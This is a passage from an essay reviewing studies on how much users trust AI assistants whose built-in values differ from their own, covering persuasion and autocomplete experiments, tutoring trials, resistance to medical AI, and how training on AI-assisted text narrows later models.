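People preferred a guesser who shared their politics to an expert who didn't, and they rated the guesser as better at sorting shapes even though they had seen both sets of results. A user who treated an assistant this way would reject its visa advice because of its views on marriage. These results come from the 97 of 154 people who had correctly noticed which sources shared their politics, so they are most relevant to users who know that the AI doesn't share their values.

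The table also gives the premise some support. Participants chose the accurate source nearly twice as often as the guesser when both disagreed with them politically. When both agreed with them, the difference was only three percentage points and could have been chance. Disagreement seems to have made people pay more attention to competence, but it also lowered their opinion of the expert so much that they consulted her less than a guesser who shared their politics.

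In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2024) found a similar effect in experiments with about 6,500 American adults. Some read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement. Others read the same argument from a source who also took a position on abortion. When readers disagreed with the source about abortion, the argument for the agreement won 13 percentage points less support than it did alone, and the argument against it became about 20 points less effective. Agreeing with the source made no clear difference. The effect disappeared when the two statements came from different sources, so it seems to have depended on what readers thought of the person making the argument.

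That asymmetry is bad for users whose values are far from an assistant's defaults. They may discount factual advice that is equally good for them, while users who share the assistant's values may judge it much as they would have anyway. But both studies presented the sources as people and used political disagreement, which probably provokes a stronger reaction than a difference over how much weight to give one's parents.

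The evidence on AI suggests the same, but the effects are smaller or harder to interpret. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), making people suspect a chatbot of political bias lowered their general trust in chatbots to give reliable information by only a tenth of a standard deviation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an exploratory result that people trusted AI less after a chatbot presented itself as a member of their political group and then disagreed with them. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the chart of an AI's values also seems to have made people less willing to accept suggestions unrelated to those values.

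Distrust doesn't always stop people from using good information. *Just the Facts* (2026) combined three experiments in which an AI gave people factual arguments against conspiracy theories they believed. The arguments reduced belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust in AI was well below average, though more trusting people changed their minds somewhat more. A wary user may therefore still learn from the facts an AI gives her, so distrust may hurt her more if it keeps her from asking at all.

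Another experiment helps explain why people may trust good factual advice too little. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, gave people equally accurate decision aids that erred either on cases most people find hard or on cases most people find easy. When an aid contradicted them, people were more willing to follow it if its mistakes resembled human ones. The aids that erred on easy cases improved people's accuracy slightly more, because they were right where people tended to be wrong, but the improvement fell further short of what was possible.

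The AI in the 100-task example also does best where the user is weaker and worst where she is strong. She easily notices its mistakes about her values, but she often can't tell that its answers about tax are better than her own. If she judges it by the mistakes she can see, she will trust it too little on facts.

### What people learn with and without feedback

A user could correct these errors if she found out which answers had served her well. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. The clearest is the third, in which 420 students answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with an assistant or read a short hint from it. In the first four rounds, the assistant always argued for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. In the last round, it argued against an answer that the student had got right with great confidence. Half the students learned the correct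 answer after each round.

| Assistant's earlier record | Persuaded in the last conversation, with feedback | Persuaded in the last conversation, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, which used questions students were unsure about, the assistant persuaded about 90% of students regardless of its record.

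The students without feedback had some ability to tell when the assistant was wrong. In the early rounds of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They often rejected its false claims but kept trusting it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

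This looks like the opposite of what Marks and colleagues found, where doubt spread too far. The difference may be how easily people could see that something was wrong. Political disagreement was obvious, while the students only suspected that the assistant was mistaken. If so, a user whose values are far from the assistant's defaults may overreact to a blunt disagreement about abortion and underreact to a long series of answers that are each a slightly poor fit for her.

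Even feedback didn't always lead to good decisions. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer they had been confident in. A good record can lead people to accept bad advice, and a good record on facts might do the same for questions about values, where that record means little. In the first experiment, students who had learned that the assistant was wrong every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them in the last round.

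Others rely on AI despite their doubts because it is convenient. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more. They could ask it questions at any hour, and one said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." They could also ask without embarrassment.

Experience alone may not help much either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 skin images with an AI's assessment of each, without revealing the true diagnoses. People's trust did not match the AI's performance any better as they saw more cases. The researchers also tested five introductions to the system. Only the one that showed how blurring or rotating an image could change the AI's answer reliably affected how well people's trust matched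 its performance case by case.

Users also have to work out why an assistant gave bad advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers, but students rated honest error and deliberate misleading about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 on average. An assistant with ill-fitting defaults usually isn't designed to mislead, but its user faces a similar problem. Unless she recognises that bad advice about her parents reflects a consistent leaning and not a one-off mistake, she has no reason to doubt the next piece of advice and doesn't know which subjects to watch.

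### Questions without an answer key

Jones and colleagues explain why people rarely get the prompt, clear feedback that helped the students. People mostly ask AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting mistakes. The results of career or financial advice come late and depend on many other things. Interpersonal and political questions may never get a decisive answer. The researchers also warn that their findings, which come from questions with correct answers, may not apply to politics and ethics.

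The woman with the job offer will find out fairly soon whether the assistant was right about her visa. If she goes abroad and her father falls ill, she will know that the year was hard, but not how the year at home would have gone. Her priorities may also have changed by the time she can look back on the decision. Most of her clear feedback will therefore be about facts, where the assistant probably does well.

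Her one advantage is that she can immediately compare advice about her parents with her own priorities, which she can't do with a tax rule. But if that is her only test, she will tend to trust whatever agrees with her. She may then reject an argument she would have accepted after a few days' thought, and she still won't notice a consideration the assistant left out.

Researchers also lack an answer key, and they have to decide which advice was bad before they can measure over-reliance. In the study of health workers, the official position was to keep recommending a clinic birth when the mother wants one and the family resists. The study counted workers as over-reliant if they believed the family should decide and followed a chatbot that agreed. That standard makes sense for an employer, but for a private decision the standard would have to come from the user's own considered values. Researchers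 could ask users about those values again some weeks later, but by then the AI's advice may have influenced their answers.

Sorting by kind of question requires less feedback. The woman only has to know that the assistant can answer questions about tax better than she can, but not questions about her parents. This works as long as the assistant's values don't affect answers that look factual. Suppose that 20 of the 70 factual tasks in the example involve a hidden choice, such as which costs of moving to list, and that the assistant's output suits her in only 40% of those. If she still accepts everything that looks factual, she gets 82.5 good results instead of 93.5, only three more than she would get by refusing everything.

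## Extra work and unwanted influence when the defaults do not fit

A user who can tell which answers suit her still has to correct the others, ignore them or do the work herself, all of which take time. She also has to read them first, which may change what she thinks. The fourth premise, that better-aimed trust improves results enough to justify the effort, depends on how much extra work and unwanted influence there is and how much of each caution can remove.

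### Suggestions written for someone else

The most detailed measurements of the effort come from an experiment on autocomplete, the grey text that appears ahead of the cursor in programs such as Gmail. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of them to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, and the others wrote without suggestions.

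The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival, although nobody had told it to favour American subjects. When Indians wrote about a public figure, they never settled on the first name it suggested. They had to type at least part of the name they wanted before the model offered it.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
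| Time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Texts in which the writer changed a suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The AI saved the Indian users 35% of their time and the American users 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI's defaults fit the Indian users poorly and made extra work for them, it wasn't enough to cancel the time they saved.

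Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Indian writers worked harder for the same gain, because they changed suggestions in more texts and sped up less with each one they accepted. Both results are weaker than they look. The first is a gap of four percentage points between 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, which chance could easily produce. The statistical test made the gap seem much more certain because it counted 100 resamples of the same texts as new data. Someone who accepts more suggestions also has more chances to change one.

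For the second result, the researchers divided each writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast but one accepts three suggestions and the other six, the first scores twice as high. The score also depends on how fast people write without help, and the Indian writers were slower to begin with. Still, they accepted more suggestions to reach a similar speed. The researchers say this could be because the suggestions were less useful to them, or because they kept accepting suggestions after these had stopped helping.

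The AI's influence is clearer in the texts themselves. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same subject was 0.48 when both wrote alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI moved Indian writing towards the Americans' natural style more than it moved American writing towards the Indians'. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right about 91% of the time for texts written alone and 84% for texts written with AI. For the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

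The essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, illustrate what was lost. One person who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, mentioned family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The second essay could be about almost any festival, though nothing in it is false and its writer may have been content with it.

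### What else could explain the difference

The Indian writers may have relied on the AI more because of their English, regardless of their values. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people writing in a second language found writing suggestions more useful than native speakers did, and they also note greater trust in AI outside the West. Since people who accept more suggestions will sound more like the AI, fluency or trust could account for part of the convergence. The researchers argue that these differences are part of how culture affects the use of AI and shouldn't be subtracted. That is reasonable if the question is what happens to Indian writers, but it leaves open how much of the effect is due to value distance.

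In the study, errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the AI's corrections to the Indians' grammar can't be the main reason that the texts converged. The loss of Indian names and dishes can't be the main reason either, because the emails about leave contained hardly any and converged the most.

The Indian participants were probably closer to the default than most Indians are, since they did paid online tasks in English and 85% of them had a degree. But everyone received a flat $2, which rewarded finishing quickly, and people writing about something that mattered to them might have accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions. The experiment also compared groups, so it doesn't show what a particular writer would have written without the AI. Someone writing a leave request may have wanted to sound like everyone else.

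### Correcting the corrections

For some users, the extra work is undoing the software's changes. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about autocorrect, grammar checkers and ChatGPT, and watched them write. Several described restoring slang that autocorrect had replaced in messages to friends. Word processors underlined their names as mistakes. One woman said she hated the red line and that it made her self-conscious about words she knew she had spelled correctly, a discomfort that would not show up in measurements of editing time.

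Asking for a better fit did not always help. The participants wrote a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue it in the same tone and vernacular. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another compared it to the dialogue in old 1970s films and found it almost disrespectful. In the economic model of communication costs, whatever a user says about herself brings the output closer to what she wants, on average, but some of these participants got a caricature after supplying a sample of their own writing.

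Yet many of the same people valued these tools for professional emails, where they wanted the standard English that spoiled messages to friends. One participant was happy for ChatGPT to answer other questions, but she avoided it for anything to do with race and wouldn't use it to plan a lesson on Black history. This is roughly what well-aimed distrust looks like, though it leaves her to plan the lesson without help.

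The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it had thirteen participants, most of them under 35 and recruited partly through the lead researcher's own networks. Some of the complaints are also about spell-checkers, which are much older than AI assistants and can't be told anything about the user beyond a list of words.

### How much of the text caution saves

Gao and colleagues showed people a chart of an AI's values in an experiment with almost the same writing tasks, which gives some idea of how much a warning can reduce reliance on the AI. Indians who saw the chart before writing, without first answering questions about their own values, took 36% of their text from the AI, compared with 51% for Indians who never saw it. Even with the warning, their share was well above the 22% for Americans who had received none.

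Participants who saw the chart first also wrote essays that were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46 instead of 0.53. About 60% of their responses included personal details, such as a family recipe or the elf who delivered new pyjamas every Christmas, compared with 39% in the group that got no warning. But the two groups that answered questions about their own values before seeing the chart wrote essays that were, if anything, more alike than those of the group without a warning. The benefit may therefore depend on details of the warning that nobody yet understands.

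The leave emails remained vague whether or not people had seen the chart. Agarwal and colleagues also found that differences in writing shrank most in this task. People may work to sound like themselves when they write about their grandmother's cooking, but accept the AI's wording when they write to their boss. This would save effort, but in an office where subordinates are expected to show deference, the tone of the email could matter more than anything in the essay about food.

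### When suggestions change opinions

A writer can delete a suggestion from her text, but it may already have affected what she thinks. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large-scale test of this. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

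The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence in the post would support the view it promoted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Laziness explains only part of this shift. People who finished quickly wrote posts closer to the assistant's view, but those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences also moved towards it. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

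People who disagreed with the assistant had some protection. They accepted fewer of its suggestions, and 30% of them noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. Still, more than half of those who disagreed called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth believed that it had influenced their argument. This grouping is rough, because the researchers asked people for their original opinion only after the task, when the assistant had already shifted some of their answers.

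In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how such shifts happen. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the AI's suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They then took their idea from the suggestion and developed it in their own words. The final text was more likely to cover a topic if the AI had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for directly copied text. The writers felt in full control because they could change anything.

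The share of text that comes from an AI can therefore understate its influence. Suppose the woman with the job offer starts writing to her parents and the assistant proposes a sentence about professional growth. She deletes it and writes a better one on the same topic. Her reliance, as Agarwal and colleagues measure it, is zero, but without the suggestion she might have begun with her father's health.

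Later experiments support this. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes an experiment by Cornell researchers in which an AI suggested biased answers as people responded to survey questions on issues such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, even among those who used none of the suggested text. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found similar shifts when people only read AI summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a publicly debated topic. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

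### People whose politics oppose the AI's

These results don't yet show that someone far from the AI's position moves as readily as someone near it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one.

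Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who had talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those made by people who had talked to the neutral chatbot. The conversations were short, with participants sending an average of about five messages per task.

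A second task dealt with obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Here too, Republicans and Democrats both moved towards the views of a chatbot with the opposite leaning. On subjects that liberals usually favour, the neutral chatbot also moved both groups in the liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot had little additional effect. People may simply have learned what, for example, an old wildlife law does and decided they liked it. But the result suggests that an assistant can shift opinions without taking a side.

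A smaller experiment suggests that disagreement can move people more than agreement does. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of the 27 people whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 9 of 27 whose chatbot always agreed and 9 of 29 whose chatbot was balanced. One reason could be that people who already hold the AI's view have little room to move towards it. Fisher and colleagues suspect this was true of Republicans who discussed conservative subjects with the conservative chatbot.

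For users far from the defaults, unwanted influence is a less obvious problem than extra work. If an assistant pulls everyone slightly towards its own position, only users who don't already hold that position will move.

### Whether noticing the bias helps

Caution would still help users if it made them resist this influence. Fisher and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the chatbot had been biased, and 54% of those with a biased one said it had. The chatbot had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who hadn't noticed the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, but the difference was clear only among Democrats discussing conservative subjects. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the researchers didn't control who noticed the bias or who knew about AI. People whom a chatbot has persuaded may also be less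 inclined to call it biased.

The Cornell experiment is more worrying for cautious users. According to Scientific American, Mor Naaman, who worked on it, said that the team warned participants both before and after, and that "nothing helped".

Warnings can work in other settings, though. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that ChatGPT became less persuasive when the researchers made Americans suspect it of bias against their party. The conversations were about misconceptions, so the suspicion probably led some people to keep false beliefs they would otherwise have corrected.

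One explanation for the difference is that a chatbot's argument comes from a recognisable source, which the listener can discount, while an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of the writer's own sentence and affects what she thinks next. A warning about the tool's politics gives her a reason to reject the suggested words but doesn't bring back the thought she was about to have. This would also fit the results of Gao and colleagues, whose warning reduced how much AI text people kept, though they didn't measure whether it protected anyone's opinions.

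If this is right, the timing of caution matters as much as the amount. The woman with the job offer may gain little by reading the assistant's advice with suspicion. She would probably do better to spend ten minutes writing down what matters to her before the assistant suggests other considerations. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues make this plausible but don't test it.

### When a changed view is a cost

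People can change their minds for good reasons, and a user who counted every change as harm could not learn from an AI. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that the host country admits dependent parents, or argues that a daughter can do her duty by paying for excellent care. If she thinks about it for a week, talks to her parents and agrees, the assistant has helped her by the standard of her considered values.

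Now suppose she never asks whether to go. She asks for help with a reply to the company, then a salary question, then a packing list. The assistant assumes in every answer that she is moving, because that is the easiest way to be helpful. After three weeks the move feels settled, though she has seen no argument for it. She has drifted into the decision, and she might have drifted the other way with an assistant that kept asking about her parents.

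The experiments contain a sign of drift, because they assigned people to assistants at random. If random assignment determines whether someone ends up approving of social media, the merits of social media can't be the whole explanation. But people's views can depend on the assignment even when the assistant gives them good reasons. Fisher and colleagues found that their conservative and liberal chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A person who hears only sound arguments for one side can respond sensibly to each of them and still reach a view that depends on which arguments the assistant selected. So besides having reasons for a new view, she should be able to hold on to it after hearing what the assistant left out.

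Philosophers discuss a related problem called adaptive preferences, in which people's preferences adjust to what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster made Aesop's fox the standard example. The fox can't reach the grapes, so it decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. People who have never had much may learn to want little, and their contentment is then poor evidence that they are well off.

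Unlike the fox, an AI user can always type her own words, but that takes more effort than accepting the default. Jakesch and colleagues similarly describe such tools as making some views easier to express than others. A user who keeps accepting the default may come to feel that it was what she wanted. Some of the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed feared something like this. One worried that children would grow up thinking the AI's way of speaking was the only proper one, and another said the corrections made people feel their own speech was wrong.

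A person may use a grammar checker to get past a recruiter and still think her own English is as good as anyone's. She hasn't adapted in this sense, because she changed her behaviour for a reason she could state and can change it back. The worry begins when she no longer sees her own English as an alternative she could return to.

Adaptation also makes the harm from a poor fit hard to measure. Suppose a user's values are at distance 2 from the default and she accepts the default anyway. If the loss is the square of the distance, her loss is 4. Over the following year her values move halfway towards the default, so the same output now gives a loss of 1. She is much better served as judged by her new values, although the assistant has not improved. A company that tracks satisfaction would record an improvement, and she might well agree that the assistant serves her better.

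There is no clean way to decide whether a user's earlier or present values should count. Her earlier values may have rested on ignorance, and her present ones may be a product of the assistant's influence. Asking whether she approves of the change doesn't settle it, because she answers after her values have changed. It helps somewhat to ask whether she would still approve if she knew how the change came about, or whether she would return to her old preference if it were as easy to act on as the new one. If her new preference disappears once the assistant stops favouring it, she probably never thought it through.

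She can also compare her present priorities with a list made before she started. If her parents have dropped from first place to fourth, she can ask herself what she has learned since. Her father's diagnosis may have turned out better than she feared, or the contract may be shorter. If she has learned nothing that explains the change, she has a reason to be suspicious of it. The test can fail in both directions, because people sometimes come to a better view without being able to say why, and they are also good at inventing reasons afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues raise the possibility that people who lack firm opinions infer them from their own behaviour. If so, someone who has just written three paragraphs in favour of moving abroad would easily explain why she wants to go.

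It is uncertain how much of this happens with ordinary assistants. The researchers mostly used models they had deliberately biased, and they chose topics on which people could still be persuaded. Jakesch and colleagues avoided subjects with entrenched views, and Fisher and colleagues picked laws that few people had heard of, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. Most people hold their views about what they owe their parents more firmly than their views about such laws. This limitation applies less to the budget task, because spending on schools and police is central to American party politics, and people still moved by several points after a short chat. The woman's sense of duty to her parents may withstand a direct argument, but it is more open to influence through the many small requests in which nobody mentions it.

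## What users lose by leaving AI unused

A user who doubts that she could resist this kind of influence can stop using AI. She then starts from her own thoughts and has no ill-fitting drafts to correct. Her loss depends on how well she can manage without AI, which the one-period model of Castro and colleagues represents as Γ, the burden of working alone. The woman with the job offer loses little by ignoring the assistant if her sister and a friend who has already moved to the same country can advise her. Without their advice, she has only official websites and her own reasoning.

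### What the alternative is worth

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It tested 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. On average, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or about two more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

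A student who can pay $75 an hour for a human tutor loses almost nothing by refusing AI. A student who can't may lose six points, although most would probably lose less because they could spend the hour with a textbook instead. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that is more relevant to people far from Western defaults. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used the Gemini assistant in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons and led the discussions, and students worked with Gemini in pairs. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true benefit could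 be very small or almost twice the estimate.

Google was testing its own product, though it paid an outside organisation to write and run the tests. The study didn't measure the students' values, but Ghana, also in West Africa, was one of the countries furthest from GPT-4o on Tao and colleagues' map. If the students in Sierra Leone are similarly far from Gemini's defaults, they benefited anyway. That makes sense, because an assistant's views on marriage or religion have little to do with how it explains fractions. A student who refused its help because of those views would lose the benefit without avoiding much harm.

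Students who started with better mathematics skills gained more. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and only about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Google suspects that motivation and difficulties with reading and digital devices hold weaker students back. People with few alternatives to AI therefore may not lose much by refusing it, because the same disadvantages can make it harder to use. The trial measured what Gemini added to lessons with a teacher, so it doesn't show what a student without a teacher would gain.

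### When access to AI doesn't help

A trial at the University of Maryland had the opposite result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The university wanted to test its AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students, so the researchers randomly chose 15 of the instructors to add it to their courses, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

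Among sections of the same course, those with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, though this estimate is less statistically certain. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

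Using the assistant probably didn't cause most of this drop. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. To account for the whole drop of 0.29, these students would have had to lose about two standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student into the bottom 3% of the class. Something else may have changed in these courses, or the two small groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The trial is therefore weak evidence that students do better by refusing AI, but it shows that a university can provide an assistant without any visible benefit to its students.

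How instructors set up the AI may explain some of the difference between the trials. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in a mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving them one. In Sierra Leone, about three quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Most instructors chose to make students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues can't tell which designs worked best, but the instructors knew their students, so they may have done some of the adapting that students would otherwise have had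 to do themselves.

All of these trials tested school and university subjects, and the benefits of AI for personal advice are less clear. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of people followed an AI's advice after a 20-minute conversation, but showed no measurable gain in well-being two to three weeks later. If that is typical, the woman would lose less by not asking AI about her parents than by not asking it about tax.

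Medical questions have factual answers, but people don't always get them from a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* (2026) reports that those using a chatbot did no better than those using traditional sources. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old, so people who refuse a current model may be giving up more than this result suggests.

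People with few alternatives may use AI without first trusting it. Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who already used AI for emotional support. Among educated and higher-income users, trust was linked to how much they used it. Among older people and those of lower socioeconomic status, use depended on practical benefits such as being able to talk at any hour. Because the survey included only users, it can't show who refuses AI or what they lose.

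### People who expect AI to overlook them

Some people avoid AI because they expect it to treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this worry "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people generally preferred a human provider to an equally good automated one, and the preference was stronger among those who saw themselves as more unique.

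A preference for human providers can lead people to accept worse care. In one experiment, people chose between providers with accuracy rates of 81% to 87% and prices of $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy and far more than price. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) add in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that people may still choose AI if it is sufficiently better. But when the difference is small, some would presumably accept a less accurate diagnosis to see a human.

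The worry about uniqueness is well founded when something unusual about a patient should change the answer, the AI doesn't know about it, and a human would have found it out. An assistant can't allow for a rare drug allergy that nobody has mentioned, while a family doctor may have it on file. The patient can mention the allergy in one sentence, but the woman's reasons for putting her parents first would take much longer to explain, and her sister already knows them. A doctor who has ten minutes for a new patient, though, may overlook as much as the AI.

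Feeling unique is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Longoni and Bonezzi found that the resistance to AI disappeared when the care was for someone else. An AI that ignores individual differences would ignore other people's too, so part of the worry seems to come from how people see themselves. Someone who feels unlike everyone else can still want the same things from a doctor as most patients do. People may also feel ordinary because their values are common where they live, even if those values are far from the assistant's defaults.

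Patients who expect a generic answer from AI may also make one more likely by leaving out details. SciTechDaily describes a study in which people wrote symptom reports averaging 255.6 characters for medical professionals but only 228.7 for chatbots. The researchers think one reason is the belief that AI can't understand an individual's situation.

Telling the AI more can also backfire. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite research in which language models recommended mental-health assessments too often for LGBTQIA+ patients and exaggerated the urgency of cases involving Black, homeless and transgender patients. The models gave weight to these characteristics where they should have given none. A patient in one of these groups has a reason to be careful about what she discloses, but if she mentions nothing about herself, she gets the model's default answer.

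A promise to listen can also make people more willing to use AI without improving their care. Longoni and Bonezzi found no resistance to AI care described as personalised. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports that 52.9% of Americans chose a human doctor over an AI clinic in a hypothetical case. The odds of choosing the clinic were 27% higher if its staff promised to listen carefully to the patient's preferences, values and goals. Respondents chose before any diagnosis was made, so they couldn't know whether the clinic would use what patients told its staff.

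### AI that other people use

A person who refuses to use AI can still be affected when others use it. A company that wants to hire her can use a model to compare candidates, draft her contract and answer her email about a later start date. A clinic can use one to decide which patients to see first, and a benefits office can use one to summarise her file, possibly without her ever knowing.

Being subject to an organisation's AI is in some ways worse than using an ill-fitting assistant, because the person affected often can't explain herself to it or reject its output. If the manager doesn't tell the model about her parents, it may treat her request for a later start date as a lack of commitment. The manager may be happy with the answer because it fits the company's aims, even though the misfit harms her.

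Patients don't always decide whether AI is part of their care. *Why AI Monitoring Faces Resistance and What Healthcare Organizations Can Do* notes that researchers studying AI monitoring usually assume patients make this decision, and that recent studies challenge the assumption. A doctor can also consult a model without the patient seeing it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes some experiments in which patients accepted a doctor with AI support as readily as one without it, and others in which they thought less of the doctor's competence, empathy or trustworthiness once they knew about the AI. Doctors who expect patients to think less of them have a reason not to mention the AI.

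Distrust can still help someone in this position, but she has to use it differently. She can ask whether AI played a part in a decision, request that a person review it, and put her circumstances in writing for any person or AI that reads her file. This takes effort, and an employer may refuse her requests. It may also require some familiarity with AI, since someone who has never seen how an assistant handles family obligations may not know what to warn the manager about.

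### What leaving does to later models

One person's decision to avoid AI can also affect other users, because developers may train later models on text that people wrote with earlier ones. Castro and colleagues study this by extending their model to many rounds. What people produce in one round, with or without AI, becomes the AI's estimate of human preferences in the next.

If everyone always uses the AI, the paper's formulas with λ = 1 imply that the variance of what people produce falls in the first round to a little over half the variance of what they want. In the simulations, variety then recovers slightly, because users explain themselves more to make up for the AI's mistaken picture of what they want. After that it keeps shrinking, in what the paper calls a "death spiral". An AI with a narrow picture of what users want is harder to steer, so more people accept the default, and the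 AI's next picture is narrower still.

Users with unusual preferences explain themselves more than others do, so their work can also form clusters further from the average. Once the AI has learned these clusters, it treats a carefully explained request as evidence that the user belongs to the nearest one, even if she wants something else.

This process slows or reverses if people can do the task themselves. People with the most unusual preferences stop using the AI first. As the AI's picture of people's preferences narrows, more people have reason to stop too, as they did with a censoring bias in the one-period model.

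When people stop using the AI, the work they do alone shows their true preferences and becomes part of the next model's training data. In some simulations, the AI recovers most of its variety within a few rounds, but then most people return to it and its variety shrinks again. Castro and colleagues prove that as long as working alone takes a finite amount of effort, the variance either stays above some minimum or keeps rising and falling. The swings are smaller if people look at the AI's output before deciding whether to keep it, because they give up on bad output sooner.

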